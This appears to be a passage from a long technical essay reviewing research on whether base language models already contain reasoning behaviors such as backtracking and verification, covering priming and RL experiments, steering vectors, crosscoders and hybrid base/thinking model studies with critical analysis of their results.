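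The placeholder control rules out the explanation that Llama only needed room to write more. Priming with an empty chain of thought even harmed Qwen, which stopped exploring the behaviors it had shown before.

The result from priming with wrong answers is the most surprising. It suggests that priming gives the model a way to search, and that the reward then reinforces the searches that succeed. But a failed Countdown solution can still contain a lot of correct arithmetic and sensible checks, so the examples were only partly wrong.

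After the model was primed with all four behaviors, reinforcement learning made backtracking and verification more frequent, but backward chaining and subgoal setting less frequent. However, each of the two declining behaviors persisted through training when the priming examples paired it only with backtracking. The decline therefore probably depends on what else the model can do, and does not show that working backward from the target is useless in this game.

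### How rare the behaviors are in pretraining text

Priming used the same game as the test, so Llama may have learned something about Countdown rather than a general habit. To get around this, Gandhi and colleagues turned to pretraining text and had Qwen-2.5-32B count the four behaviors in 200,000 randomly sampled documents from OpenWebMath and FineMath, two collections of mathematical web pages. Backtracking and verification were infrequent even there, which is not very surprising because people usually leave failed attempts out of the solutions they publish. But a behavior that is rare per document can still occur many times in trillions of tokens.

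The researchers then used the same classifier to divide OpenWebMath documents into an enriched set with the behaviors and a control set with hardly any of them. Qwen-2.5-32B rewrote every document as a question, a passage of thinking and an answer. Each dataset had 8.3 million tokens, which is tiny by pretraining standards. After continued pretraining on the enriched set, Llama improved about as much as Qwen under reinforcement learning, and it kept using the behaviors throughout. When Llama was pretrained on the control set instead, it improved only a little and behaved much like the original Llama.

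This experiment is in some ways more convincing than the priming, because it uses varied mathematical text and its control contains real reasoning in the same format. But a larger Qwen model rewrote the text, and the researchers explicitly instructed it to include the target behaviors in the thinking for the enriched set, while omitting this instruction for the control set. Llama was therefore learning partly from Qwen's reasoning, not only from what people had written, just as the primed Llama had learned from Claude. Both interventions resemble small-scale distillation, so their results should not count as results for reinforcement learning alone.

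A base model can also lack things other than these behaviors. Liu and colleagues found that training the same Llama-3.2-3B on mathematical web text before reinforcement learning was enough to make the reinforcement learning much more effective, even though they had not selected the text for any behavior. Ordinary text may have helped because their benchmark, MATH-500, requires much more mathematical knowledge than Countdown.

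Deciding when to measure a model's "initial" behaviors is also becoming harder. OLMo-3, for example, had already picked up most of its use of "wait" during mid-training. *ExpRL* (2026) even uses reinforcement learning for mid-training, before a second stage of reinforcement learning.

### What Llama did and did not have

Gandhi and colleagues' results partly support the claim that base models already contain reasoning behaviors. The model that showed the behaviors at the start gained more from reinforcement learning, as one would expect if the training mostly amplifies existing behaviors. But the claim doesn't hold for Llama-3.2-3B, at least if "contain" means that the behaviors appear reasonably often in sampled text. Evidence from Qwen models, which dominate this literature, therefore can't simply be extended to base models in general.

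Whether Llama already had the behaviors in some hidden form is harder to tell. One could argue that a model can learn to search from only a thousand examples if it already has most of the ability. But five passes over those examples changed the model's weights, and every example showed how to search in the exact game that came next. A cleaner test would trigger the behavior without changing the weights.

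The answer may also depend on the task. *PersRM-R1* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, to judge how well responses fit a particular user's personality and style. After supervised training alone, the researchers observed only subgoal setting. All four behaviors appeared during reinforcement learning, including statements such as "Let me double-check". The paper concludes that the starting model did not inherently reason this way about personality. That goes a bit too far, since the supervised training could have suppressed behaviors the model had before. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat a rate measured on arithmetic puzzles as a fixed property of a model.

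### How far the causal claim holds

 

Gandhi and colleagues conclude that the behaviors are a causal factor in self-improvement. The evidence is good for backtracking in Countdown but weaker for the other behaviors, because every priming dataset with real reasoning included backtracking. The priming controls contained no reasoning, so we can't use them to separate the effect of backtracking from the effect of seeing any worked solution.

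Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) made the missing comparison in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*. They used a search program to write solutions with an exact number of backtracks. In each backtrack, the solution enters a wrong branch, returns to the last valid step and continues correctly. They trained models on these solutions before reinforcement learning. The models were already instruction-tuned, so this is not a strict replication on base models. The table gives the final accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on Countdown, Sudoku and Arc 1D, a puzzle about finding the rule that transforms a row of colored cells.

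| Training before reinforcement learning | Arc 1D | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4% | 47.9% | 0.0% |
| Solutions without backtracking | 90.1% | 38.9% | 14.4% |
| One backtrack | 86.9% | 69.7% | 0.0% |
| Two backtracks (Sudoku: five) | 86.1% | 60.8% | 28.9% |
| Three backtracks (Sudoku: ten) | 84.8% | 32.4% | 0.0% |

Preparing the model with worked solutions that had no backtracking left it worse at Countdown than no preparation, while solutions with one backtrack helped a lot. One backtrack also worked better than none for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and the newer Qwen3.5-2B, where accuracy rose from 35.2% to 47.6%. These results support Gandhi and colleagues on Countdown, the game they also used, but three backtracks were worse than none for the 3B Qwen model, so more backtracking is not always better.

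On Arc 1D, accuracy rose from 23.4% to 90.1% without any backtracking, presumably because the examples taught the model the hand-written transformation rules that solve these puzzles. A large gain after priming can therefore be misleading, because it can come from the content of the examples. Cai and colleagues conclude that harder tasks need more backtracks, but their evidence is limited to three tasks, and the Sudoku scores jump between 0.0% and 28.9% in a way that looks more like unstable training than a consistent trend.

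They also tested how much errors in the examples matter. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached similar Countdown accuracy after training on correct solutions from its own model family (37.5%) and on incorrect ones (40.5%). But when the researchers paired each question with the reasoning for a different question, reinforcement learning almost completely failed. The reasoning therefore has to address the question it is paired with, and the outward form of backtracking is not enough.

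Another weakness is that a judge looking for explicit checks could miss implicit ones. Late in training, Gandhi and colleagues' Qwen model stopped writing remarks such as "8\*35 is 280 which is too high" and tried one combination after another until it found the answer, which was arguably still checking. Countdown also favors backtracking more than most reasoning tasks would, because it is a game of trial and error, played here by 3-billion-parameter models.

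### Ten base models on mathematics

In a broader test, *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied GRPO directly to ten base models, using about 8,000 problems from GSM8K and MATH for each and rewarding only correct answers. The researchers used GPT-4o to identify which responses to OlympiadBench problems contained verification, backtracking, subgoal setting or enumeration (working through possibilities one by one). Accuracy in the table is averaged over six mathematics benchmarks.

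| Base model | Behaviors during training | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Subgoal setting rises four- to fivefold | 18.5% → 36.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Frequent from the start, little change | 40.3% → 55.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | Frequent from the start, little change | 45.9% → 61.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Verification and enumeration rise three- to fourfold | 10.6% → 22.0% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | Verification and backtracking rise from nearly 0% to about 50% | 27.6% → 49.6% |
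| Mistral-7B | Rare throughout | 5.3% → 18.6% |

Mistral-Small-24B had no priming, and Zeng and colleagues describe its reflection as emerging from scratch. In one example, the trained model substituted its solution back into the original expression, found that it failed and wrote "let's try another possibility". This makes the model a difficult case for the view that behaviors must already be clearly present before reinforcement learning can use them.

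"From scratch" is probably too strong. With eight attempts at each of 8,000 problems, a behavior present in 1% of responses would still appear 640 times in one pass through the data. Reinforcement learning can amplify a behavior even if its starting rate looks like zero on a chart. The result does show that a low starting rate doesn't necessarily prevent improvement, and that Gandhi and colleagues' Llama might have done better with other problems or settings. For example, Zeng and colleagues found that Mistral-7B's training collapsed on hard problems, where the model rarely earned a reward.

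The two larger Qwen models improved by about 15 points with almost no change in how often they used the behaviors. They may have learned to use them at better moments or more competently, or they may have improved in some unrelated way, and counting the behaviors can't distinguish these possibilities. Mistral-7B went from 21.2% to 75.0% on GSM8K while the behaviors stayed rare, so a model can evidently improve a lot on easy problems without them.

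Zeng and colleagues trained Mistral-Small-24B on about 15,000 short, good-quality solutions before reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose quickly at first, but the model ended up less accurate than when reinforcement learning started from the base model, and it verified, backtracked and enumerated less. More supervised steps made this worse. Together with the damage from empty chains in Qwen and from solutions without backtracking in Countdown, this result suggests that supervised examples can remove useful behaviors as well as add them.

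### Models with known pretraining data

These experiments don't show where Qwen's behaviors came from, because Alibaba has not disclosed its synthetic training data. Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, avoided this problem by pretraining their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters, on open datasets. The mixtures included up to three collections of solved problems. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 contain solutions written as code, each in its own style, and OpenMathInstruct2 contains solutions in ordinary language. These differences let the researchers see which collection the model's answers resembled after reinforcement learning on GSM8K questions.

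The models soon answered almost entirely in one format. In a 150-million-parameter model trained on all three collections, TinyGSM's format became dominant within the first pass through the questions, at the same time as the largest gain in accuracy. With a stronger penalty for drifting away from the original model, the model still gave some answers in ordinary language, and its final accuracy was similar.

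Models did not always converge on the format that was initially most common or most accurate. One small model initially wrote 62% of its solutions in OpenMathInstruct1's style and 28% in TinyGSM's, yet converged on TinyGSM. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the starting proportions were similar, but the model converged on OpenMathInstruct1 and ended up performing worse. Its TinyGSM answers had initially been more accurate. The 1-billion-parameter model favored ordinary language, which had been its rarest format. Initial frequency is a poor guide to what reinforcement learning will amplify, even when researchers know all of the model's pretraining data.

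Choosing a format doesn't account for all the improvement. A 1-billion-parameter model whose training data included solved problems only from TinyGSM improved from 4.8% to 9.6% on MATH-500 after further training on the easier GSM8K questions. Choosing a format is also much simpler than deciding when to backtrack, because a model can commit to code or prose in its first few tokens, whereas useful backtracking depends on detecting an error partway through a solution.

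## A direction for backtracking found inside a base model

Priming changes a model's weights, so it can't show whether the model already had some hidden basis for backtracking. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked for one in the activations of the base model Llama-3.1-8B. They used these activations to compute a direction that makes a distilled thinking model backtrack, but not the base model. This is good evidence that the base model represents something relevant to backtracking. If anything, the direction's lack of effect on the base model counts against the stronger idea that the base model can already backtrack once something triggers it.

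### Steering vectors in distilled models

The method comes from *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025), which studied three models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. The models wrote reasoning for 500 tasks, and GPT-4o sorted the text into six behaviors. Two, restating the task and making deductions, were about as common in ordinary models, so the researchers steered only the other four: backtracking, expressing uncertainty, testing examples and adding knowledge.

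For each behavior, they subtracted the model's average activation over all the text from its average activation where the behavior occurred. They included the token just before each passage, where the model presumably "decides" what to do next. This gave one candidate vector *v* per layer. To choose a layer, they estimated how much adding the vector would change the model's next-token probabilities:

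change ≈ *v* · *g*

where *g* is the gradient, which measures how sensitive those probabilities are to each number in the activations. The middle layers scored highest. In the Llama model, they chose layer 12 for backtracking.

On 50 new tasks, adding the backtracking vector in distilled models made backtracking more common, and subtracting it made backtracking rarer. The vectors for uncertainty and example testing worked the same way. Venhoff and colleagues measured how much of the text showed each behavior, not whether the answers improved. They also computed every vector from a thinking model, so the results don't show whether the directions existed before distillation.

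### Running the same text through two models

Ward and colleagues addressed that question with a pair of models: Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the thinking model that DeepSeek made from it by distillation. They proceeded in five steps:

1. The thinking model wrote reasoning texts for 300 prompts.
2. GPT-4o marked the sentences in which it backtracked.
3. The researchers ran these same texts through both models and recorded the activations.
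4. They computed one backtracking vector from each model's activations.
5. They added each vector to each model while it generated new text, and counted how often it wrote "wait" or "hmm" as a share of all words.

In step 3, the base model therefore only processed the thinking model's reasoning. The researchers could compute a vector from the base model without having it generate any backtracking itself.

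The vector is a difference of means:

*v* = MeanAct(*D*₊) − MeanAct(*D*)

MeanAct(*D*) = (1/|*D*|) Σ over texts *i* of [ (1/|*S*ᵢ|) × Σ over positions *s* in *S*ᵢ of *A*ᵢ(*s*) ]

Here *D* is the full set of texts, *D*₊ the subset with backtracking, *S*ᵢ the chosen token positions in text *i*, and *A*ᵢ(*s*) the activation at position *s*. For example, if each activation had only two numbers, and the average was (0.9, 0.3) before backtracking and (0.4, 0.2) overall, the vector would be (0.5, 0.1). The subtraction removes whatever all the reasoning texts have in common, such as being about a puzzle.

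Ward and colleagues found that the best vectors came from about 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began, usually near the start of the preceding sentence. Vectors taken from the backtracking itself worked less well. At the earlier position, the model has not yet read the word "wait", so the vector must reflect something in the preceding text that tends to come before a change of course, not just the word itself. The most effective vectors came from around layer 10 of the model's 32 layers.

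### A representation without a working mechanism

| Vector computed from | Added to the thinking model | Added to the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Many more backtracking words | No backtracking |
| Thinking model | Many more backtracking words, a comparable effect | No backtracking |

The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means that vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are perpendicular. This is high, because Llama's activations have 4,096 dimensions, and two random directions in a space that large would have a similarity very close to 0. But it is roughly what one might expect, since both vectors come from the same texts and the thinking model started from the base model's weights. It is more informative that the base model's vector works in the thinking model at all.

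A poor vector can't explain why the base model doesn't backtrack, because even the thinking model's vector fails there. Ward and colleagues conclude that both models represent the same thing, but only the thinking model uses it to start backtracking. On their account, distillation taught the model to backtrack in response to a signal it already had, which they call repurposing.

This supports the second of the four meanings of "already contains", that the base model has an internal representation tied to the behavior. It doesn't support the third, that the model can use the behavior effectively once something triggers it. The base model may represent whatever precedes backtracking only because that helps it predict other people's text. A workshop listing titles the paper *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Mechanisms in Base Models*, but "representations", the word in the paper's other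 title, fits the evidence better than "mechanisms".

Thinking models can also hold information that is hard to use. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a simple classifier detected faulty reasoning from a model's activations with an AUROC of 0.95, meaning it would rank a random faulty example above a random correct one 95% of the time. Four attempts to use the signal to correct the errors failed. One of them, copying activations from correct reasoning into faulty reasoning, made the output incoherent and reduced accuracy to 0%. Because that intervention was so destructive, it is weak evidence about whether the signal normally has any influence. Still, the failures are a reason not to assume that a model can act on a signal just because a classifier can detect it.

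### Ruling out simpler explanations

The vector might increase backtracking just by disturbing the model, so Ward and colleagues tried five other interventions on the thinking model: adding its average activation, adding random noise, scaling up its activations, and adding vectors for deduction and for restating the problem. The backtracking vector had a clearly larger effect than any of these. Noise did make "wait" somewhat more common, though, and the text still seemed coherent to the researchers. Perhaps the thinking model has learned to reconsider when its processing is unusual. If so, a small part of the vector's effect may come from the disturbance.

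Another possibility is that the vector directly promotes the word "wait". To test this, they used the logit lens, which multiplies a vector by the model's output matrix to show which tokens it would favor if it went straight to the output. Their score was the average over the relevant tokens:

score(*v*) = (1/*n*) Σ over tokens *t* of *u*ₜ · *v*

where *u*ₜ is the output direction for token *t*, and the *n* tokens are those containing "wait" or "but". The base-derived vector from layer 10 had no significant positive score. Vectors from later layers did promote these words, but they were less effective for steering. So the layer-10 vector probably carries something more abstract, which later layers of the thinking model turn into "wait". The test rules out only the direct route to the word, but that was the trivial explanation.

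### One component among several

When Ward and colleagues examined individual texts token by token, they found the direction active in many places unrelated to backtracking, which makes it harder to interpret. The thinking model sometimes backtracked when the direction was inactive, and sometimes carried on when it was active. Steering with the direction was also effective only at moderate strengths, not small ones. The researchers suspect it is one of several signals the model combines when it backtracks.

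These were case studies, but Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) reached a similar view with a different method and the same two models in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*. They trained a crosscoder, a small network that describes the activations of both models with one shared list of features, in this case 32,768. It shows roughly which features belong to the base model, the thinking model or both. They then estimated how much each feature raised or lowered the probability of "wait" and examined the 50 that raised it most and the 50 that lowered it most.

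Many of these features were common to both models, which fits the idea that distillation repurposes representations already in the base model. None of the 50 features that most promoted "wait" was specific to the base model. Features specific to the thinking model were more common among those that suppressed the word than among those that promoted it. So distillation seems to have adjusted what keeps the model from reconsidering, as well as what leads it to reconsider. Troitskii and colleagues warn that their sorting of features by model is imperfect, so the proportions are approximate.

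Steering along the direction of a single feature changed how the thinking model reasoned, making it start over, express uncertainty or wrap up with an answer, but didn't reliably improve its results. On 100 MATH-500 problems, its accuracy was 81% without steering, between 79% and 84% when steered with each of three features, and 61% with a fourth. Typical responses became 21% to 45% longer in all four cases.

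### Does the direction encode low confidence?

In a summary of their work, Ward and colleagues cautiously describe the direction as some concept "upstream of backtracking", and they aren't sure that it represents any single concept. Uncertainty is a natural guess, since people often reconsider when they are unsure, but their tests for something like uncertainty were inconclusive.

Venhoff and colleagues' earlier results had hinted at a connection between backtracking and uncertainty. Their vectors for the two behaviors were moderately similar, while most other pairs had little in common. But GPT-4o had chosen the passages for both vectors, and Ward and colleagues later noticed that it labeled some backtracking sentences as uncertainty. Overlapping labels could produce similar vectors even if the model represents the two behaviors separately.

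In *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by asking the models how confident they were. They studied three 32-billion-parameter thinking models at the points where a model proposes an answer and could stop. The models often continued. Although 84% to 89% of the texts contained only one distinct answer, the models proposed it about five to nine times on average. After each proposal, the researchers had the model rate its confidence from 0 to 9. They computed a confidence direction from the difference between average activations at high and low confidence. For comparison, they computed a commitment direction from the difference between activations at the final proposal and at earlier ones.

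They then steered the models in both directions along each vector, and measured the distance between the two results.

| Model | Direction | Range in probability of a backtracking word | Range in stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | Confidence | 58.5 points | 4.7 |
| Olmo 3 32B | Commitment | 55.6 points | 1.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | Confidence | 64.5 points | 4.3 |
| Qwen 3 32B | Commitment | 64.1 points | 1.2 |
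| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Confidence | 74.4 points | 6.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Commitment | 81.4 points | 0.6 |

The confidence direction controlled backtracking about as well as the direction extracted for that purpose, and increasing confidence made a backtracking word less likely. The backtracking direction had little effect on confidence. The two directions were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.03, so a model can have at least two quite separate directions that affect the same behavior.

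Under the logit lens, the confidence direction in Olmo corresponded to words like "questionable" at one end and "flawless" at the other, while the commitment direction corresponded to words like "However" and "But". The direction that Ward and colleagues found doesn't promote backtracking words either, so in this respect it looks more like the confidence direction. I wouldn't rely too heavily on this resemblance, because the main experiments by Cheng and colleagues use only thinking models and don't show that a base model tracks its confidence this way.

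Their distilled model also complicates the comparison. In Olmo and Qwen 3, whose training included RLVR, activation along the confidence direction predicted fairly well whether the model would settle on its answer (correlations of 0.49 and 0.64). In the distilled model, that correlation was zero, though the activation still tracked the probability of a backtracking word. The thinking model that Ward and colleagues steered was also distilled. Cheng and colleagues point out that steering shows a direction can change backtracking, but doesn't show that the model normally relies on it to the same extent.

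### How much the failure in the base model shows

The result depends on counting "wait" and "hmm", but the base model may backtrack without using those words. Even thinking models can differ in how often they write "wait". Kou and colleagues found that R1-Distill-Llama-8B writes it 4.8 times per 1,000 tokens. OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, also trained on another model's reasoning, writes it only 0.2 times per 1,000 tokens and tends to start sentences with "but" or "perhaps" instead. If the steered base model had changed course with "Let us use another method", the count would not have included it.

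The measure is imperfect in the thinking model too. Ward and colleagues compared a search for "wait" with GPT-4o's labels. Without steering, GPT-4o labeled 63% of the sentences containing the word as backtracking. At the strongest steering tested, it labeled only 48% that way, so steering may partly produce the word without the behavior. The researchers judged about 83% of the sentences found by keyword to be real backtracking, which is more reassuring, but they were checking their own measure.

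In *From Emergence to Control*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) got a more positive result from pretrained models. Qwen2.5-1.5B reflected in only 0.6% of its responses to MATH-500 problems. When they gave it a distilled model's reasoning up to just before a "wait", it reflected in 18.6% of cases. The model may have been imitating the style of the supplied text, but it produced the reflection itself.

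They also computed a difference-of-means vector from the tokens just before reflection, and steered with a different formula:

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*(*h* · *v*)

This amplifies whatever the activations *h* already contain along *v*, whereas Ward and colleagues added the same vector regardless of the activations. Steering raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500 from 44.8% to 56.8%, while forcing the model to continue with "wait" raised it to 46.0%. Steering also made its responses about twice as long. On a set of difficult science questions, steering lowered its accuracy slightly, from 16.2% to 14.8%.

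The two experiments measured different things, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the failure in Llama. Zhu and colleagues report accuracy and length for the steered Qwen models, so the gain might come from more careful step-by-step work rather than from backtracking. The model family could also matter, since Qwen's base models reflect much more readily than Llama's. Zhu and colleagues also raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 44.0% to 57.7%, but that model had already gone through instruction training.

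The biggest limit of the Llama result is that it comes from one distilled model. The claim that training teaches a model when to reason, not how, covers only reinforcement learning, so its proponents could accept the failure in base Llama and still hold the claim. Testing the claim would require repeating the experiment on a base model and a version of it trained with RLVR alone.

Other vectors might still work even though this one failed. A difference of means describes where activations differ on average, and it isn't calculated to improve the base model's reasoning. Researchers can instead optimize a vector for its effect. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) did this with reinforcement learning in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, and vectors of this kind do change which problems base models can solve.

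## Steering a base model with a thinking model's timing

If training teaches a model when to reason and not how, a base model should do much better when it is steered using a thinking model's timing. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff et al.) tests this with hybrid models, in which the base model writes the text while signals from a thinking model determine when to steer it and with which vector.

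The paper's two versions report quite different results. In the October 2025 version, which Venhoff and colleagues presented at a NeurIPS workshop, the best hybrid closed 91% of the accuracy gap between the base model and the thinking model. The 2026 version, for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), covers nine pairs of models. Its hybrids close about 76% of the gap for models trained with RLVR and 11% for distilled ones. The pair that reached 91% in the 2025 version reaches only 14.3% in this one.

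### Sorting sentences into kinds of reasoning

Venhoff and colleagues wanted to derive their categories of reasoning behavior from the models' activations, whereas Gandhi and colleagues had chosen four behaviors in advance. They had thinking models answer 12,102 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test that covers subjects from physics to law, and split the resulting reasoning into 430,122 sentences. For each sentence, they averaged the activations over its tokens to get one list of numbers, *x*.

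They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that squeezes *x* into a short code *z* and tries to rebuild *x* from it:

*z* = TopK(*W*ₑ(*x* − *b*ₑ))

*x̂* = *W*_d *z* + *b*_d

The network learns the matrices *W* and the offsets *b* by minimizing the squared distance between *x* and *x̂*. TopK keeps the three largest entries of *z* and sets the rest to zero. Researchers usually give *z* many more entries than *x* has, so that the network can pick out fine details. Here *z* had between 5 and 50 entries, while *x* had at least 1,536, so each entry of *z* had to stand for a broad kind of sentence. The largest entry gives the sentence's category.

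OpenAI's o4-mini named each category after reading 200 sentences from it. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, one category contains sentences like "Wait, hold on, is that correct?", while others contain arithmetic or restatements of the question. GPT-4.1-mini scored how recognizable and distinct the categories were. Venhoff and colleagues compared six layers and ten different numbers of categories for each thinking model, then chose a number beyond which adding more brought little improvement. The 2026 version uses 5 to 15 categories per model.

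Venhoff and colleagues first tried to measure how distinct the categories were using the angles between the categories' directions in the autoencoder. The cosine similarities were close to 1, so the directions were nearly parallel and the measure barely distinguished a good set of categories from a bad one. They therefore relied on GPT-4.1-mini's judgment, and they acknowledge that nobody has checked its scores against human ones. This is a real weakness if the categories are meant to describe how models reason. It matters less for the hybrid, which needs only a workable way of dividing up the text, and they expect that other ways would have done about as well.

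### A vector for each category

A direction that describes how sentences differ won't necessarily make a model write one kind rather than another. Venhoff and colleagues therefore optimized a separate steering vector for each category inside the base model. They took the 8,192 sentences that activated the category most strongly and kept the 2,048 that the base model found least probable. They then adjusted the vector *v* to minimize

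loss(*v*) = −Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | the text before *y*ₜ, with *v* added to the activations)

where *y*ₜ is each token of the thinking model's sentence and *p* is its probability under the base model. A low loss means that the base model, with the vector added, finds the thinking model's sentences likely. The base model's own weights stay fixed.

This procedure, unlike a difference of means, searches for any vector that works in the base model. Venhoff and colleagues added each vector a little over a third of the way through the network, where earlier work had found steering most effective.

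They also trained one general vector, called the bias vector, on randomly chosen passages of the thinking model's reasoning. It should capture what these passages have in common, such as writing in the first person. The category vectors could then capture only what is particular to each kind of sentence.

The paper's phrase "without any weight updates" refers to the base model's weights; the steering vectors are still trained. For the smallest pair, the 15 category vectors and one general vector contain 24,576 trained numbers, compared with the base model's 1.5 billion weights. Vectors this small seem unlikely to contain solutions to particular problems, especially since they came from MMLU-Pro and the tests used other questions.

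### How the hybrid writes a solution

The hybrid produces its text one token at a time:

1. The thinking model reads everything written so far, and the autoencoder reads its activations to find the most active category.
2. The base model computes candidates for the next token with that category's vector added at several strengths.
3. The thinking model scores the candidates, and the program keeps the one it finds most probable.
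4. The program adds this token to the text and starts again.

Suppose the base model has just written "so the total is 48." If the thinking model's activations at this point resemble those of a sentence that checks a result, the program adds the checking vector. At a low strength, the base model might continue with "Therefore", and at a higher strength with "Let", as in "Let me verify". If the thinking model assigns "Let" a higher probability, the hybrid writes "Let", and the base model then has to carry out the check.

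Step 3 limits the text to what the thinking model might have written, because otherwise that model's activations could become an unreliable guide. But it also lets the thinking model influence the wording, which complicates the interpretation of everything that follows.

### Results of the October version

Venhoff and colleagues tested five pairs of base and thinking models on 500 problems each from GSM8K and MATH-500. The base model got the same step-by-step prompt with and without steering, so the prompt can't explain any difference in results.

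| Base model and thinking model | MATH-500: base → hybrid → thinking | Gap recovered, MATH-500 | Gap recovered, GSM8K | Tokens steered, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 66.2% → 68.4% → 78.6% | 17.7% | none to recover | 10.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 27.8% → 29.6% → 79.8% | 3.5% | 56.1% | 15.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 58.6% → 75.4% → 86.4% | 60.4% | 64.7% | 7.8% |
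| Qwen2.5-32B, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 59.4% → 74.6% → 86.0% | 57.1% | 81.8% | 9.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, QwQ-32B | 63.4% → 84.4% → 86.4% | 91% | 57.9% | 12.0% |

The GSM8K percentages are less impressive than they look. Qwen2.5-32B already solved 92.6% of the 500 problems and its distilled counterpart solved 94.8%, a difference of 11 problems. The hybrid solved 9 more than the base model, which gives the 81.8% in the table (9 out of 11). In the smallest pair, the thinking model did worse than the base model, so there was no gap to close.

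MATH-500 leaves more room for improvement, and the gains there for the three largest pairs are too big to be chance. But some of the variation clearly comes from chance or an unreported difference between runs. Qwen2.5-32B appears twice as a base model, with the same prompt and benchmark, and scores 59.4% in one run and 63.4% in the other.

Across the pairs and both benchmarks, the base model produced between 6.5% and 21.5% of output tokens under steering. In the 32-billion-parameter pairs, the program added the vector at every position of the preceding text whenever it steered, so each intervention affected more than a single token. The thinking model also had to read all of the text, including the unsteered parts. A hybrid therefore takes at least as much compute to run as a thinking model, and its value is as an experiment.

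With QwQ-32B on MATH-500, 87% of the steered tokens fell into four categories: stating known equations, presenting conclusions, numeric computation and planning next steps. The planning category includes sentences like "Let me think again", but most of the steering in these categories was toward the ordinary forward work of solving a problem. With the distilled 14B model, 61% of the steering went to restating the problem and 36% to remarks such as "Hmm" and "Let me think". Readers would therefore misread the 91% if they took "reasoning behaviors" to mean mainly checking and backtracking.

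### A general nudge does most of the work

Venhoff and colleagues removed or scrambled parts of the hybrid one at a time in the QwQ-32B pair to find out which ones mattered. The accuracies are theirs, and the last column is calculated from them with the usual formula.

| Version tested on MATH-500 | Accuracy | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 63.4% | 0% |
| General vector only | 76.8% | 58% |
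| General vector, with random vectors in place of the category vectors | 77.2% | 60% |
| General vector, with the right category vectors chosen at random | 77.8% | 63% |
| Full hybrid | 84.4% | 91% |

The general vector raises accuracy by 13.4 points without any choice of category, which is almost two thirds of the hybrid's 21-point gain. The category vectors add another 7.6 points when they are the trained ones and the thinking model selects them. If either condition is missing, they add almost nothing.

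Venhoff and colleagues conclude that a more verbose style explains only part of the improvement and that the right direction has to come at the right time. The second conclusion is fair, since a difference of more than six points on 500 problems is probably not chance and is what one would expect if timing matters. But the experiment that chose categories at random changed *which* behavior the program triggered as well as when, so the 6.6-point drop does not measure timing alone. On these figures, most of the gain has little to do with triggering the right behavior at the right moment.

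To see what the general vector does, the researchers had o4-mini compare 500 pairs of responses written with and without it. The base model alone tended to write a bare numbered list and jump to formulas. With the vector, it restated the problem, explained its steps, recalled relevant theorems and verified intermediate results.

Venhoff and colleagues describe this as a matter of style and structure. But verifying intermediate results is one of the behaviors in dispute, and the base model seems to have done it usefully under constant steering. If so, this is fairly good evidence that the base model could already check its work. It is weaker evidence that what it lacked was a sense of *when* to check, since a tendency to write thorough solutions everywhere would have closed more than half of its gap with the thinking model.

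### One pair, two results

The 2026 version repeats the QwQ-32B experiment on MATH-500, with a very different outcome.

| Version | Base | Hybrid | QwQ-32B | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 63.4% | 84.4% | 86.4% | (84.4 − 63.4) / (86.4 − 63.4) = 21.0 / 23.0 = 91% |
| ICML 2026 | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | (66.3 − 60.9) / (98.3 − 60.9) = 5.4 / 37.4 = 14% |

(The published figure is 14.3%. The rounded accuracies give 14.4%.)

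QwQ-32B's score rose by almost 12 points, which widened its gap with the base model, and the hybrid's score fell by 18 points. The hybrid's fall reduced the recovery far more. If only QwQ-32B's score had changed from October, rising to 98.3%, the hybrid would still have recovered 60% of the gap. If only the hybrid's score had changed, falling to 66.3%, it would have recovered just 13%.

QwQ-32B running alone uses no steering vectors or categories, so its higher score must come from how the researchers ran or graded it, such as the prompt, the sampling, the maximum length or the marking method. The scoring changed in at least one way. A single run on 500 problems can only produce multiples of 0.2%, and all the October scores are such multiples. The later figures of 60.9%, 66.3% and 98.3% are not, so they must average several runs or use a different number of graded answers.

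The categories also changed, and the vectors changed with them. QwQ-32B still has ten categories from the same layer, but the October list had one for planning next steps, while the 2026 list has one for brief self-checks such as "Wait, let me confirm" and another for guessing at missing answer options. Any of these changes could have contributed to the drop in the hybrid's performance, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which did.

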